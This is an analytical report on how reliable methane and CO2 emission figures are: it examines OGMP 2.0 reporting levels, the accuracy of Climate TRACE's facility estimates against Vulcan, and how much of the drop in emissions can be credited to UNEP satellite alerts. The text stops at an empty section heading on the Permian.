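Suppose a site has 40 gas-driven controllers, 500 valves and joints, and 4 storage tanks, with illustrative emission factors of 0.1, 0.002 and 0.5 kg an hour per item. The estimate is then 4 + 1 + 2 = 7 kg an hour, or 61 tonnes a year. If a relief valve sticks open for 60 days and releases 100 kg an hour, it emits 144 tonnes, more than double the estimate for the whole site, and brings the true total to 205 tonnes. The estimate is still 61 tonnes because the site's equipment hasn't changed.

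An emission factor can include an average allowance for faults, but it then overstates emissions at sites without faults, and it doesn't help anyone find a stuck valve. The errors can add up across a region, which may help explain why MethaneSAT's total for the Permian was so far above the US inventory's.

### From estimates to whole-site measurements

OGMP 2.0 grades a company's data separately for each asset, such as a field or a gas plant. UNEP defines five levels:

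| Level | What the company reports | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One total for an asset or a country | Estimate |
| 2 | Totals for broad categories, such as venting or flaring | Estimate |
| 3 | Emissions for each type of source, using generic factors | Estimate |
| 4 | Emissions for each type of source, using factors specific to that source | Direct measurement or advanced engineering calculations |
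| 5 | Level 4 data, reconciled with measurements of whole sites | Measurement at two scales |

To reach Level 5, a company measures total emissions at a representative sample of sites, often with aircraft or drones, and compares the results with its source-by-source figures. Suppose a crew measures the equipment in the example but skips the relief valve, so its total is 7 kg an hour. An aircraft then measures 107 kg an hour from the whole site. The company has to explain the difference of 100 kg an hour, which should lead it to the valve.

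It also has to work out how long the valve was open. If it assumed the aircraft's reading applied all year, it would report 937 tonnes instead of 205. EDF's *Leveling Up 2025* (2025) notes that Petrobras, Brazil's national oil company, finds it hard to reconcile short surveys with annual totals.

A company as a whole can earn one of two Gold Standard awards. Gold Standard Reporting requires it to reach Level 5 for its material assets, which together produce 95% of its emissions, within three years for those it operates and five years for those a partner operates. Gold Standard Pathway requires a reduction target, data on all its assets and a detailed plan to meet those deadlines, so a company can have Pathway status while most of its figures are still estimates.

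A company can have Gold Standard Reporting status without all of its data being at Level 5. In 2025 the companies with this status produced 17% of the world's oil and gas, but only 7% of world production was at Level 5. Small assets and the longer deadline for partners' assets could explain some of the difference. OGMP 2.0 (2026) also says the award is for companies that "strive for" Level 5, which is a looser test than reaching it. The share of production at Level 5 is therefore the better measure of progress.

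### What changed between 2025 and 2026

UNEP published its latest annual results on 15 October 2026. The table compares them with the previous October's.

| | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Member companies | 153 | 163 |
| Share of world oil and gas production | 42% | 43% |
| Companies with a Gold Standard award | 65 Reporting, 50 Pathway | 90, type not stated |
| Production with either award | 32% | 33% |
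| Production at Level 5 | 7% | 16% |
| Coverage in Europe | 87% | 88% |
| Coverage in North America | 49% | 48% |
| Coverage in Central Asia | 17% | 16% |
| Methane that members reported | 2.5 million tonnes | About 2.5 million tonnes |

The 2026 Gold Standard and Level 5 figures come from ABC Color (2026), a Paraguayan newspaper, and the regional figures from Folha de Pernambuco's *Emissões de metano não são medidas corretamente, alerta ONU*. ABC Color doesn't separate Gold Standard Reporting from Gold Standard Pathway. If its 90 companies all have Gold Standard Reporting, the number rose from 65, but if the count includes Pathway companies, the total fell from 115. The 33% figure probably covers both awards, because UNEP's November statement, reproduced by Business News This Week, describes a third of production as "on track" for the Gold Standard.

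Production at Level 5 more than doubled while membership barely grew, so most of the progress came from existing members improving their data. According to OGMP 2.0, 69% of reported emissions are now based on measurements. Without new members, growth in Level 5 production will soon slow. In March 2026 the partnership forecast that Level 5 would reach about 25% of world production by 2027 but only about 30% by 2030.

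Coverage varies even more between countries than between regions. According to OGMP 2.0's figures for 2025, members had a stake in nearly all production in Azerbaijan, Norway and Qatar, 88% in Kazakhstan, 50% in the United States, 22% in Algeria, 9% in Turkmenistan, and none in Iran, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. These are rough estimates because ownership is complicated. The Queenslander's *Gas industry urged to pull ’emergency brake’ on warming* (2026) gives 56% for the United States.

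### Why better measurement can raise reported emissions

When a company starts to measure whole sites, it often finds methane that its estimates left out. Devon Energy, a US producer, reported methane emissions four times as high after it began regular surveys with airborne lasers. Cheniere, the largest US exporter of liquefied natural gas (LNG), reported emissions nearly five times as high. EDF says ground crews with infrared cameras could not reach up to 58% of the emissions that aircraft detected at Cheniere's plants.

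EDF calls the overall pattern a "u-curve", in which methane intensity per barrel of oil equivalent is highest for companies at Levels 1 and 2, falls at Levels 3 and 4, and rises again at Level 5. The fall at Levels 3 and 4 could mean that some generic factors are too high, or that companies repair sources as they find them. Howell (2025) concludes in *Leveling up* that generic factors generally understate real emissions. However, the increase at Level 5 is not universal. UNEP reports that whole-site surveys confirmed the Level 4 figures at some assets and revealed large differences at others, more often onshore.

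This makes trends hard to interpret. Suppose a company estimates 1,000 tonnes one year, measures 4,000 the next and cuts that to 3,000 in the third. Its reported emissions have tripled since the first year, although it has made a real cut of 25%. Total reported emissions can also fall even if a company repairs nothing. Eni, the Italian oil company, reported 60% less methane in 2024, mainly because it stopped counting ventures it didn't operate. If it had counted the same way in both years, the fall would have been 5%.

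Comparing companies that stay at Level 5 from one year to the next is more informative. EDF found that these companies' methane intensity fell in 2024 and suggests that routine monitoring led to real improvements. But the finding covers only one year, and the companies that reached Level 5 first may have been unusually committed to cutting methane.

### What critics say about the partnership

A company can refuse to join or report without breaking any law. Of the 144 members due to report in 2025, seven did not. The partnership's main penalty is commercial, because a supplier that reports to a high standard can help its European customers meet their import requirements.

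Outsiders also can't check most of the data. UNEP receives figures for each asset but can publish them only with the company's permission. In 2025, 22 companies gave permission, twice as many as the year before, but the published emissions fell from 28,600 to 18,700 tonnes, less than 1% of what members reported. UNEP argues that its experts check the confidential data, including against satellite observations. The public still can't compare a satellite's reading at a particular site with the operator's figure.

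Members propose their own measurement methods, which lets them choose favourable ones. UNEP reviews these plans and rejects some of the data. It accepted 35% of the 187 assets that companies reported at Level 5 in 2024, and 82% of 289 in 2025. UNEP attributes the higher acceptance rate to companies learning how to reconcile their figures. Without the asset data, outsiders can't rule out that the reviewers became more lenient.

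The rules are less strict for ventures run by a partner, where the member may have little control. According to OGMP 2.0's *Venture Engagement Guidance* (2026), UNEP judges members on whether they made "reasonable efforts" to improve the data. The 43% figure for world production includes these ventures, but EDF calculates that members who submitted data directly operated only 26% of world production in 2024.

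The largest gap is production outside the partnership. Hindustan Times' *Methane emissions from fossil fuels remained at record high levels in 2025* (2026) cites IEA estimates of global methane emissions of 45 million tonnes a year from oil and 36 million from gas. If members emitted in proportion to their share of production, they would emit about 35 million tonnes, 14 times what they report.

Some of that difference is probably real, because members have more offshore production, which emits less, and may run better equipment. But UNEP acknowledges a "substantial gap" between members' reports and scientific studies, and nearly a third of reported emissions still come from estimates. The low total is therefore weak evidence that members are 14 times cleaner than average.

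Measuring methane doesn't commit a company to a particular repair, either. EDF's *Pledges to Progress 2025* (2025) finds that only seven of the companies that produce 80% of the world's oil and gas have a credible strategy for cutting methane. Members have had individual successes. Woodside, an Australian producer, traced 70% of the methane at one facility to three turbines, and changing how it runs them could save 700 tonnes a year.

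### What made companies join?

One of several reasons UNEP and member companies give for measuring methane is that it helps companies find escaping gas, which they can then capture and sell. This is a good reason to measure, but it doesn't explain the timing, because lost gas had value long before 2020.

European policy fits the early dates better. According to OGMP 2.0, UNEP, the European Commission, EDF and others launched the partnership with 62 companies in November 2020. UNEP's 2025 list includes 55 companies that joined in 2020, 52 of them based in Europe. Only ten of the 55 mainly produce oil or gas. The rest run pipelines, storage sites, terminals and local gas networks, whose leaks are often too small for satellites to detect.

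UNEP began its satellite alerts in 2023, so they can't have prompted these companies to join. Kayrros was publicising very large leaks by mid-2020, which could have had some influence, but most early members weren't companies Kayrros was naming.

Membership grew fastest in 2023, when it rose from 85 to 120, and it reached 147 in 2024. Around that time, UNEP piloted its alerts, newspapers reported on Turkmenistan's leaks, oil companies signed a new decarbonisation charter, and the EU's methane law took effect in August 2024. The total number of alerts then nearly tripled between November 2024 and October 2025, but membership grew by only six. This is some evidence that alerts were not the main cause of the growth, although many of the companies most willing to join were already members.

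Companies with well-known leaks offer a more direct test. Gazprom, Sonatrach, Türkmengaz, Energy Transfer and Buzachi Neft had drawn attention for large methane releases or persistent leaks, and none was on UNEP's 2025 list. In Kazakhstan, KazMunayGas joined in 2023, the year of the Karaturun blowout, but it didn't operate the well. The list also doesn't give the month it joined, so it may have done so before the blowout.

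Buyers may influence companies more than publicity does. OGMP 2.0 says its members cover 87% of Japan's gas supply chains and 92% of South Korea's, and both countries use its data to assess LNG suppliers. Qatar and Australia, two large LNG exporters, also have some of the highest coverage. But Algeria, which sells gas to Europe, has low coverage, and the prospect of EU import requirements evidently hadn't persuaded Sonatrach, its state oil company, to join.

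Government policy seems to matter for methane commitments more broadly. In *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025*, the IEA finds that company commitments to near-zero emissions cover more than half of world oil and gas production, up from less than 20% in 2021. Less than 10% of production is covered only by voluntary industry pledges, and the IEA concludes that most of the industry appears to be following governments. These are commitments to cut methane rather than measure it, but the joining dates also suggest that government policy matters.

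Satellites may have influenced companies indirectly, since evidence of large leaks could have helped persuade governments to regulate methane. The dates when companies joined wouldn't reveal that effect. Satellites have a clearer role once companies are members. For example, Malaysia's national oil company, PETRONAS, worked with its partners to reduce flare emissions after a satellite detected methane. UNEP also uses satellite data to check company reports. But much of the new measurement comes from aircraft, drones and ground instruments, which can detect smaller leaks.

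### Could private schemes replace US government reporting?

US companies have a separate duty to report greenhouse gases to the government, but EPA may remove most of it. Its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program requires annual reports from about 8,200 entities. In September 2025, EPA proposed ending the requirement for 46 of the 47 source categories and treating the petroleum sector separately. The effect on oil and gas methane therefore depends heavily on what EPA decides for that sector.

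EPA later moved the deadline for 2025 data from 31 March to 30 October 2026 to give itself time to finish the rule. The National Association of Manufacturers, a US trade group, supports the delay in *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program’s Future* (2026) but warns against losing a cheap reporting system that regulators have checked. It says that without it, companies with business abroad might have to rely more on expensive verification services run by foreign firms.

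OGMP 2.0 could fill some of that gap for oil and gas, but it covers only about half of US production and keeps most asset data confidential. Private certifiers could also help. They assess gas so that producers can market it as low in methane, and certified gas reached about 7.5% of world output in 2024, according to Earthworks' *Big Oil’s Big Methane Is Still a Big Problem*. But certifiers don't always require measurements, so a company could replace a government report based on emission factors with a private certificate based on the same kind of estimate.

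## How accurate are Climate TRACE's estimates for single facilities?

Climate TRACE's estimates are too rough to judge most single power plants, although they are much more accurate for a whole country. In a comparison of 1,791 US power plants, only 10% had an estimate within 20% of the reference figure.

Climate TRACE, a coalition that former US vice-president Al Gore co-founded in 2019, publishes monthly emissions estimates for about 2.8 million sources. Like companies at the lower levels of OGMP 2.0, it usually multiplies a facility's activity by an emission factor, but it has to estimate the activity without the company's records.

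### From a cloud of steam to tonnes of carbon dioxide

Few satellites can measure carbon dioxide from a single power plant, and they rarely pass over the same one. Couture and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes*, describe the alternative that two members of the coalition developed. Many coal plants have large cooling towers, or scrubbers that remove sulphur from the exhaust. Both give off white clouds of water vapour when the plant runs, and ordinary satellite images can show them. The calculation is:

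CO₂ = capacity × hours in the year × capacity factor × carbon intensity

A power plant's capacity factor is its actual output as a share of its maximum output. Its carbon intensity is the carbon dioxide it emits per unit of electricity.

For a hypothetical 1,000 MW coal plant, software examines the area around the cooling towers in each satellite image and predicts whether the plant is running, and how hard. The software was trained on images of other plants with known hourly output. A second model combines the predictions into 30-day averages. If these give a capacity factor of 0.50 for the year, the plant generates 1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.50 = 4.38 million MWh. At 0.95 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, it emits about 4.2 million tonnes.

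Suppose the true capacity factor is 0.65 and the true carbon intensity is 1.05. The plant then emits about 6 million tonnes. The error in capacity factor makes the estimate 23% too low and the error in carbon intensity makes it 10% too low, so together they make it 30% too low (0.77 × 0.90 ≈ 0.70). If the true carbon intensity were 0.85 instead, the errors would partly cancel and the estimate would be only 14% too low.

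An error of 0.15 in the capacity factor is realistic. For plants outside the training data, Couture and colleagues report a typical error of 0.14 in the United States and Europe and 0.24 in Türkiye. Across 207 plants, the typical error in annual emissions was about 2 million tonnes, which is small for the world's largest plants but a third of the true emissions in the example.

Steam can be a misleading sign of whether a plant is running. It is harder to see in hot, dry weather, so the model may underestimate plants in hot regions. The satellites pass at around 11 a.m., so the estimates can be wrong for a plant that runs mainly in the evening. A plant that switches off its scrubber can look idle while it pollutes more. The tests covered plants in the United States, Europe, Australia, Türkiye and India, but none in China, which has the highest emissions from electricity.

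### Most power plants get a national average

Couture and colleagues applied this method to 1,042 plants. By their estimate, these make up 3% of the world's power plants but produce 32% of power-plant emissions. For most other plants in its database, Climate TRACE used the average capacity factor for the plant's fuel and country.

| Source | How Climate TRACE estimates activity | How it estimates the emission rate |
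|---|---|---|
| Power plants with suitable steam plumes | Satellite images | Averages by fuel, technology and country |
| Most other power plants | National average for the fuel | Averages by fuel, technology and country |
| US city roads | Traffic predicted from satellite images | National averages for vehicle types and fuel economy |

None of these methods measures carbon dioxide directly. The images help with only one factor in the calculation, so even a perfect reading of a steam plume could produce a wrong total.

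Climate TRACE also estimates methane, including from more than 13,600 landfills. By October 2025 IMEO had recorded only 1,809 plumes from waste sites worldwide, so Climate TRACE almost certainly models most of its landfills without a measured plume. Such a model might be reasonably accurate for an average landfill of a certain size, but it can't detect a cracked cover or a broken gas pipe at a particular landfill. Plume images are more useful for finding these faults, which operators can fix quickly.

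### The test against US power plants

*Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions* (Gurney, Aslam and colleagues, 2024) compared Climate TRACE's power plant estimates with Vulcan, a US emissions database that Kevin Gurney's group at Northern Arizona University built. Vulcan's power plant data are based mainly on emissions reported to the EPA and fuel use reported to the Energy Information Administration.

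The group later tested Climate TRACE's road estimates in the same way. Both studies divide the difference between Climate TRACE's and Vulcan's figures by the average of the two, so if Climate TRACE's figure is half of Vulcan's, the difference is −67%, not −50%. The table also shows the difference between the combined totals as a percentage of Vulcan's total.

| Climate TRACE data | Sample | Mean relative difference, as published | Combined total compared with Vulcan's |
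|---|---|---|---|
| Power plants, from steam, 2019 | 65 plants | −1.1% | 6% lower |
| Power plants, from averages, 2019 | 1,726 plants | −50.0% | 13% lower |
| City roads in 2021, earlier version | 599 urban areas | +63.1% | 77% higher |
| City roads in 2021, later version | 260 urban areas | −70.4% | 51% lower |

The steam-based estimates were close to Vulcan's on average but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 46%. Only 28 of the 65 were within 20% of Vulcan's figure. These results may overstate the method's accuracy, because Couture and colleagues trained their models on EPA's hourly data for dozens of US plants, probably including many of the 65. The errors could be larger in countries that publish no such data.

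The estimates based on averages were much worse, with only 151 of 1,726 within 20%. Gurney and colleagues mainly blame the national capacity factor. Climate TRACE used about 0.33 for US gas plants, but nearly a third of the gas plants had a capacity factor of about 0.02. For those plants, the assumption alone makes the estimate more than 16 times too high.

That makes the direction of the published error puzzling. Gurney and colleagues report that Climate TRACE's figures for individual plants were lower on average, but their main explanation implies that many were far too high. They also report a positive mean difference and a negative total difference, which is impossible if they subtracted the figures in the same order both times. The sign of the 50% may therefore be reversed. The combined total could still be too low if Climate TRACE overestimated many small plants and underestimated some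 large ones.

Errors in both directions also explain why Climate TRACE's total is much better than its individual estimates. The differences from Vulcan at the 1,726 plants add up to 62% of Vulcan's total when their signs are ignored. Most of them cancel, so Climate TRACE's total is only 13% lower than Vulcan's.

When a national average is applied to every plant, some of the errors cancel automatically. Suppose a country has two gas plants of the same size, with capacity factors of 0.64 and 0.02. Using the average of 0.33 for both gives the right national total, but it understates the busy plant's emissions by nearly half and overstates the other's by a factor of more than 16. An accurate national figure is therefore little evidence that the figures for single plants are accurate.

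### The dispute over city roads

To estimate road emissions, Climate TRACE predicts the traffic on each stretch of road from satellite images, multiplies it by the road's length and applies average emission rates. *Assessing the accuracy of the Climate Trace global vehicular CO2 emissions* (Gurney, Aslam and Dass, 2026) compares two versions of these estimates with Vulcan's.

The earlier version estimated 33% more driving than Vulcan and 34% more carbon dioxide per mile. The two errors multiplied, so its total emissions were 77% higher. Much of the gap per mile came from fuel economy. Climate TRACE assumed that cars travel 20.9 miles per gallon, while Vulcan's median was 27.2.

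In the later version, released in 2025, Climate TRACE multiplied its traffic predictions by 0.3255 to match national figures from EDGAR, a global emissions database. Its estimate of driving was then 64% lower than Vulcan's, but its emissions per mile were still 34% higher. The higher rate per mile offset part of the error in traffic, so total emissions were 51% lower than Vulcan's.

Climate TRACE (2026) replied three days after publication that the researchers had used "outdated, anomalous data". It blamed a bug that had affected only its city dataset, from late March 2025 until it published corrected data that May. It says its city estimates have since differed from Vulcan's by 6–7% on average, and its county and national estimates by no more than 1.4%.

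The dates support part of this defence, since Gurney and colleagues submitted their paper in October 2025, months after the correction. Their result for the later version shouldn't be used to judge the current data. But the reply doesn't address the earlier version, which was 77% too high by Vulcan's figures. It also doesn't mention the scaling factor, which Gurney and colleagues describe as part of the method rather than a bug.

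The 6–7% figure comes from Climate TRACE itself and doesn't show how much the error varies between cities. If high and low estimates cancel out in the average, estimates for individual cities could still be far off, as the steam-based power-plant estimates were.

The two sides also give different but possibly compatible accounts of their contact. Climate TRACE says the researchers didn't discuss their results with it before publication, while Gurney and colleagues say the group never answered several enquiries about its documentation.

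Climate TRACE does not seem to have published a similar reply about power plants. Gurney, Aslam and colleagues report in a conference abstract, *Assessing the accuracy of the Climate Trace global vehicular and power plant* (2026), that an updated comparison shows agreement improving in some respects and worsening in others. They still advise caution in using the estimates below the national level.

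### How independent is Vulcan?

Gurney was comparing Climate TRACE with Vulcan, his own group's product. He also has a financial interest in Vulcan's reputation, because he owns shares in Crosswalk Labs, which distributes Vulcan data. Climate TRACE has since announced a collaboration with Crosswalk Labs to improve its road estimates, so the two are not simply competitors.

The power-plant comparison is the stronger of the two because Vulcan's figures come largely from monitors and fuel records. Gurney himself reported bias in the federal data in *Bias present in US federal agency power plant CO2 emissions data* (Gurney, Huang and Coltin, 2016), but Vulcan's stated uncertainty for power plants is about −20% to +10%, far too small to explain most of the differences.

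Vulcan's road figures are themselves modelled. Gurney and colleagues report almost no average difference between Vulcan and estimates based on 810 traffic-counting stations. *Advancing high resolution US onroad fossil fuel carbon dioxide* (2026), however, reports that Vulcan was 14.5% too low on average at a sample of monitoring sites. Neither result could explain a gap of 51%. But both databases use the same US traffic data, so comparing them might not reveal an error in those data.

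### Which uses can tolerate these errors?

| Use | What has to be accurate | Are the tested estimates good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking cities | Their order | Probably, for cities of very different sizes |
| Choosing sites to inspect | The rough size of emissions | Sometimes, if someone then measures the site |
| Choosing a supplier | The difference between two facilities | Only with data specific to each facility |
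| Publicly accusing a company | The figure for one site, with a known margin of error | Rarely |
| Fining a company | A measurement that can withstand a legal challenge | No |

Estimates can rank emitters well even when every figure is wrong. Both versions of the city estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with Vulcan's because the errors were roughly proportional across cities, so a large city still came out well above a small one. Couture and colleagues likewise argue that their estimates are already useful for comparing power plants, even if they don't measure emissions perfectly.

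A change in method can look like a change in emissions, which makes progress harder to track. If a city's boundary had stayed the same, a move from 77% above Vulcan's figure to 51% below it would have looked like an emissions cut of over 70%, even if people drove as much as before.

Averages are especially unhelpful for choosing a supplier, because two gas plants with the same capacity and technology could get the same estimate even if one runs all year and the other runs for a few days. Estimates based on images of each plant could help a buyer compare them, but only if the plants' emissions differ by more than the likely error in the estimates.

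Climate TRACE's *About the data* lists files that give a confidence rating for each source and identify its owners, so users can check how far to trust a figure. Climate TRACE also publishes the capacity factor and emission rate behind each power-plant estimate, which let Gurney and colleagues trace the errors. But if a newspaper reports an owner's emissions figure without the confidence rating, readers could mistake a weak estimate for a measurement. The company could then disprove the figure with its own fuel records.

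### Who uses the estimates?

Companies have shown interest in Climate TRACE's data mainly because of their supply chains. Gurney and colleagues cite a 2023 Bloomberg report that Boeing, Tesla and General Motors were signing up to use it. In June 2025 Climate TRACE announced work with an unnamed global carmaker and TASA Analytics on emissions from steel and aluminium.

Governments are starting to use Climate TRACE data for planning. In September 2026, Maryland's environment department and the University of California, Berkeley, began working together to improve the state's methane plan with tools that draw on the data. A related tool tracks methane for 36 states, provinces and regions in 15 countries. Climate TRACE has also worked with a UNEP centre on using its landfill estimates to develop projects under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, which lets countries trade emission cuts.

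These announcements describe partnerships and tools, but none includes an example of a company dropping a supplier, a landfill project going ahead or a government changing a rule because of an estimate. Companies may have made such decisions privately. Maryland's plan could provide a clearer test if the state publishes which priorities changed and whether site measurements confirmed the estimates.

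## How much methane was cut, and how much of that is due to monitoring?

The sources that stopped emitting after UN alerts had probably been releasing about half a million tonnes of methane a year, roughly 0.4% of the world's methane from fossil fuels. Some would have stopped without an alert, and the published cases don't show how many. UNEP's headline figure of 1.2 million tonnes is the total that the first 41 sources released before they stopped, not the amount they released each year.

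### Past releases, not yearly cuts

UNEP's wording changed during 2026. In May, according to Down To Earth, it gave the 1.2 million tonnes as the combined emissions of the 41 sources, and Baker specifies that the sources released this methane after early 2023. In July, UNEP described a climate benefit comparable to removing the annual emissions of almost 24 million cars, in a statement published by UNRIC. By November, it was describing "total cuts" equivalent to 26 million cars, in a statement reproduced by Business News This Week.

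In the November statement, UNEP also credits five more sources with 125,000 tonnes but doesn't explain whether this is a yearly rate or a total, though it is probably a total. UNEP equates it with nearly 2.5 million cars, using the same 20 cars per tonne as for the earlier figure, and then adds the two figures.

Repairing a leak can't undo what it has already released. The methane that a repair avoids is:

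avoided methane = average emission rate × extra time the leak would have lasted

The Algerian well at Hassi Messaoud emitted about 27,500 tonnes of methane a year. Repairing it avoided 275,000 tonnes if it would otherwise have leaked for another ten years, but less than 14,000 if the operator would have fixed it six months later anyway. The well emitted about 49,000 tonnes from January 2023 until it stopped leaking in October 2024, but the amount avoided doesn't depend on that total.

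If the 41 sources stopped in mid-2025 on average, they released 1.2 million tonnes over about two and a half years, or 480,000 tonnes a year. The rate would be 600,000 tonnes a year if the average stopping date were the end of 2024, and 360,000 if it were May 2026.

The car comparisons are harder to use. *Artificial intelligence for methane detection* (Mateo-Garcia, Allen and colleagues, 2025), an IMEO paper, converts the Algerian figure to 484,000 cars. It counts a tonne of methane as 81 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years and assumes that a car emits 4.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Over 100 years, the same methane equals only 167,000 cars. Ashenews Daily reports that UNEP compared a six-month leak in Nigeria to 400,000 cars. That figure is a total for the whole leak, whereas the Algerian figure is a yearly rate, so the two can't be ranked.

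### From a few images to a yearly total

A satellite image shows an emission rate at one moment, so any total depends on how long the source was emitting. For the Algerian well, Mateo-Garcia and colleagues averaged the hourly rates from the 2024 images and multiplied by 24 and 365 to estimate the annual total. This is reasonable for a leak that appears in every good image.

For an intermittent source, the average emission rate must include the images without a plume. A source that emits 3 tonnes an hour on 30% of passes releases about 7,900 tonnes a year. Averaging only the images with plumes would give 26,300 tonnes. UNEP didn't explain in its July and November statements how it treated intermittent sources, so the 1.2 million tonnes could be too high for that reason.

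Mateo-Garcia and colleagues make the opposite choice elsewhere in their paper, where they assume that each of 2,776 detections behind IMEO's alerts lasted only three hours. This gives a total of 56,000 tonnes. A single source emitting all year at the average detected rate of 6.7 tonnes an hour would release more than that, about 59,000 tonnes. They call their assumption very conservative because many of the sources were persistent.

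Estimates for the Chilean landfill at the top of UNEP's list show the same problem. UNEP estimates that it emits more than 102,000 tonnes a year, according to Envirotec's *UN satellite methane monitoring will now include landfills and coal mines* (2026). UCLA's average of 5.5 tonnes an hour for 2025 implies about 48,000 tonnes a year. The landfill's emissions may have changed between the two estimates, but a yearly figure based on a few satellite passes could plausibly be off by a factor of two.

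### How the cuts compare with global emissions

| Source or change | Tonnes of methane | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 41 sources linked to MARS by May 2026 | 1.2 million | Since early 2023 |
| Five more by November 2026 | 125,000 | Probably since early 2023 |
| All 46, estimated yearly rate | About 500,000 | One year |
| Possible cut if countries had acted on alerts promptly | About 6 million | 2025 |
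| Possible cut from established rules in every country | Over 40 million | One year |
| All methane from fossil fuel operations | 124 million | 2025 |

The last three figures come from the IEA's *Global Methane Tracker 2026* (2026), which finds no sign that fossil-fuel emissions fell in 2025. Output reached a record, but lower emissions per unit of oil and gas offset the growth. The IEA estimates that emissions per unit from production and processing have fallen by about 10% since 2019. At the 2019 rate, these operations would have emitted roughly 7 million tonnes more methane in 2025. The sources linked to MARS could account for at most about 7% of that reduction, even if they had all stopped emitting before 2025 began. Most of the reduction must have other causes, unless the alerts led to many repairs that UNEP doesn't count.

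The IEA's figure of 6 million tonnes assumes that operators stop each source within 30 days of the first alert. Many couldn't do this; some of the sources in OGCI's campaigns, for example, needed equipment that takes one to two years to install. But the estimate still indicates how much the unanswered alerts matter, because it is about 12 times the yearly emissions of all the sources that have stopped.

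Even 6 million tonnes is small beside the IEA's estimate of the cuts from established rules, such as limits on flaring and venting, regular leak inspections and equipment standards. Norway banned non-emergency flaring in 1971, decades before these satellites existed, and now has the lowest methane intensity of any producer. A country can therefore control methane without satellite alerts, but Norway's offshore fields differ from Turkmenistan's old onshore ones, so other countries might not get the same result from the same rules.

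Atmospheric methane levels can't show how well the alerts work. The World Meteorological Organization reported in October 2026 that methane reached a record 1,948 parts per billion in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *'Another Year, Another New Record'* (2026). Raising that level by one part per billion takes roughly 2.8 million tonnes, so a cut of half a million tonnes would lower it by less than 0.2 parts per billion. Farms, landfills and wetlands also emit methane. Natural sources alone produce over a third of global emissions, and their year-to-year changes could easily hide the effect of 46 repairs.

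### Why an empty pass is weak proof of a repair

After an operator reports a repair, IMEO checks whether satellites still detect methane at the site. If a source has persistence p, and each pass is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no plume on n passes without any repair is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With a persistence of 30%, one empty pass has a 70% chance of occurring even if nobody has repaired the leak.

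| Persistence before the alert | 1 empty pass | 3 empty passes | 8 empty passes | Passes needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 43% | 29 |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 6% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 0.4% | 5 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.8% | Under 0.01% | 2 |

The chance that the leak is still there depends both on these percentages and on how likely a repair was to begin with. Suppose operators fix 10% of sources with 30% persistence. The chance that a given source has been fixed then rises from 10% to only about 24% after three empty passes, and to about 66% after eight. If the operator has sent a credible account of the repair, the starting chance is much higher, so the same images give more confidence that the source is fixed. This is a good reason for IMEO to require both the account and the images.

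*Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* reports that satellites detected several plumes at the Neft Daşları offshore complex in Azerbaijan in July and August 2024. The operator then installed low-pressure lines to recover gas from two of the sources and committed to dealing with the rest later. Satellite images taken afterwards, some with plumes and some without, matched what the operator had told IMEO.

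In practice, satellite passes aren't fully independent of one another, which makes the problem worse. At Yemen's Kamil field, a well with a deep casing failure stopped emitting when the operator halted production or attempted repairs, then started again. Older satellite images showed 130 plumes there. The operator permanently shut the well in April 2025, after it had released an estimated 19,000 tonnes of methane in a year. If several passes had found no methane during one of the earlier pauses, the well could have seemed permanently repaired. A source that vents mainly in winter, like the Algerian gas field in OGCI's campaign, could similarly show no emissions in eight summer checks.

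A partial repair can also push a leak below the detection limit. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues estimate that Sentinel-2's chance of detecting a source reaches 90% only at about 2.5 tonnes an hour. In metered tests, their software detected 5 of 13 releases between 0.75 and 2 tonnes an hour. A leak cut from 3 tonnes an hour to 1 could therefore look fully repaired in the images. More sensitive satellites can detect what remains of the leak if they pass over while the source is emitting.

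### Would the leaks have ended anyway?

Many plumes disappear without an alert. *Global Tracking and Quantification of Oil and Gas Methane Emissions*, an analysis of 2021 satellite images, linked 58% of the plumes it examined to places where methane appeared at least twice. For many of the others, a monitor that had sent an alert after the only plume could have wrongly credited the alert when a brief release ended on its own.

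The evidence that an alert caused the repair varies between cases, and the Algerian well is one of the stronger ones. Besides the timing, Mateo-Garcia and colleagues cite response forms and public statements in which Algerian officials and the operator attributed the work to MARS. In Libya, the researchers' software found a source at a site IMEO hadn't known about. The operator traced it to tanks of oil-based drilling mud and ended the emissions by reusing the mud. The alert prompted the investigation, but the operator might have reused the mud later without it.

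The largest source that stopped in early 2026, a flare in Iraq, is weaker evidence. The flare, probably in the Zubair field, had released about 61,000 tonnes of methane since 2023. Baker reports that the operators diverted its gas to a newer facility. Such a facility usually takes years to plan and build, so an alert probably wasn't the main reason for building it, though it could have hastened the switch. Eni, the lead operator, didn't confirm that it had closed this source. The flare accounts for more than three-quarters of the past emissions from the six sources that stopped by May, so the tonnage for those months depends heavily on one doubtful case.

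Gas prices are another possible cause. A leak of one tonne an hour wastes gas worth about $1.4 million a year at $3 per million British thermal units, or $4.6 million at $10, using the IEA's energy content for methane. The IEA estimates that, at 2025 prices, companies could avoid over 35 million tonnes of fossil-fuel methane a year at no net cost. The Middle East crisis pushed prices up in 2026, so operators that could sell the gas they saved had more reason to repair leaks that year, whether or not IMEO contacted them.

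Alerts have the same selection problem as landfill rankings, because monitors send them just after seeing a plume. In a group of sources with 30% persistence, all are visibly emitting on the day of the alert, but only 30% will be on a later pass. The number of plumes therefore falls by 70% even if nobody repairs anything. This effect is strongest for the sources with the lowest persistence, and a study that compares only the images before and after an alert can't correct for it.

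Adding satellites can hide a real fall in emissions, because they detect more releases. In 2026 the IEA added data from instruments that detect releases above one tonne an hour. It had previously relied on TROPOMI, which has a threshold of five. The change brought large events in 11 more countries into its estimates. A fall in detections is more informative than a rise, if cloud and coverage haven't changed much. The IEA reports fewer super-emitting events at oil and gas sites in Algeria and Argentina in 2025, which is encouraging, particularly since Argentina answered all its MARS alerts. But the alerts may not have caused the fall, because countries that answer them may also enforce their rules better. Similarly, Turkmenistan's low response rate may have the same causes as its leaks.

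### New Mexico, Texas and the Permian

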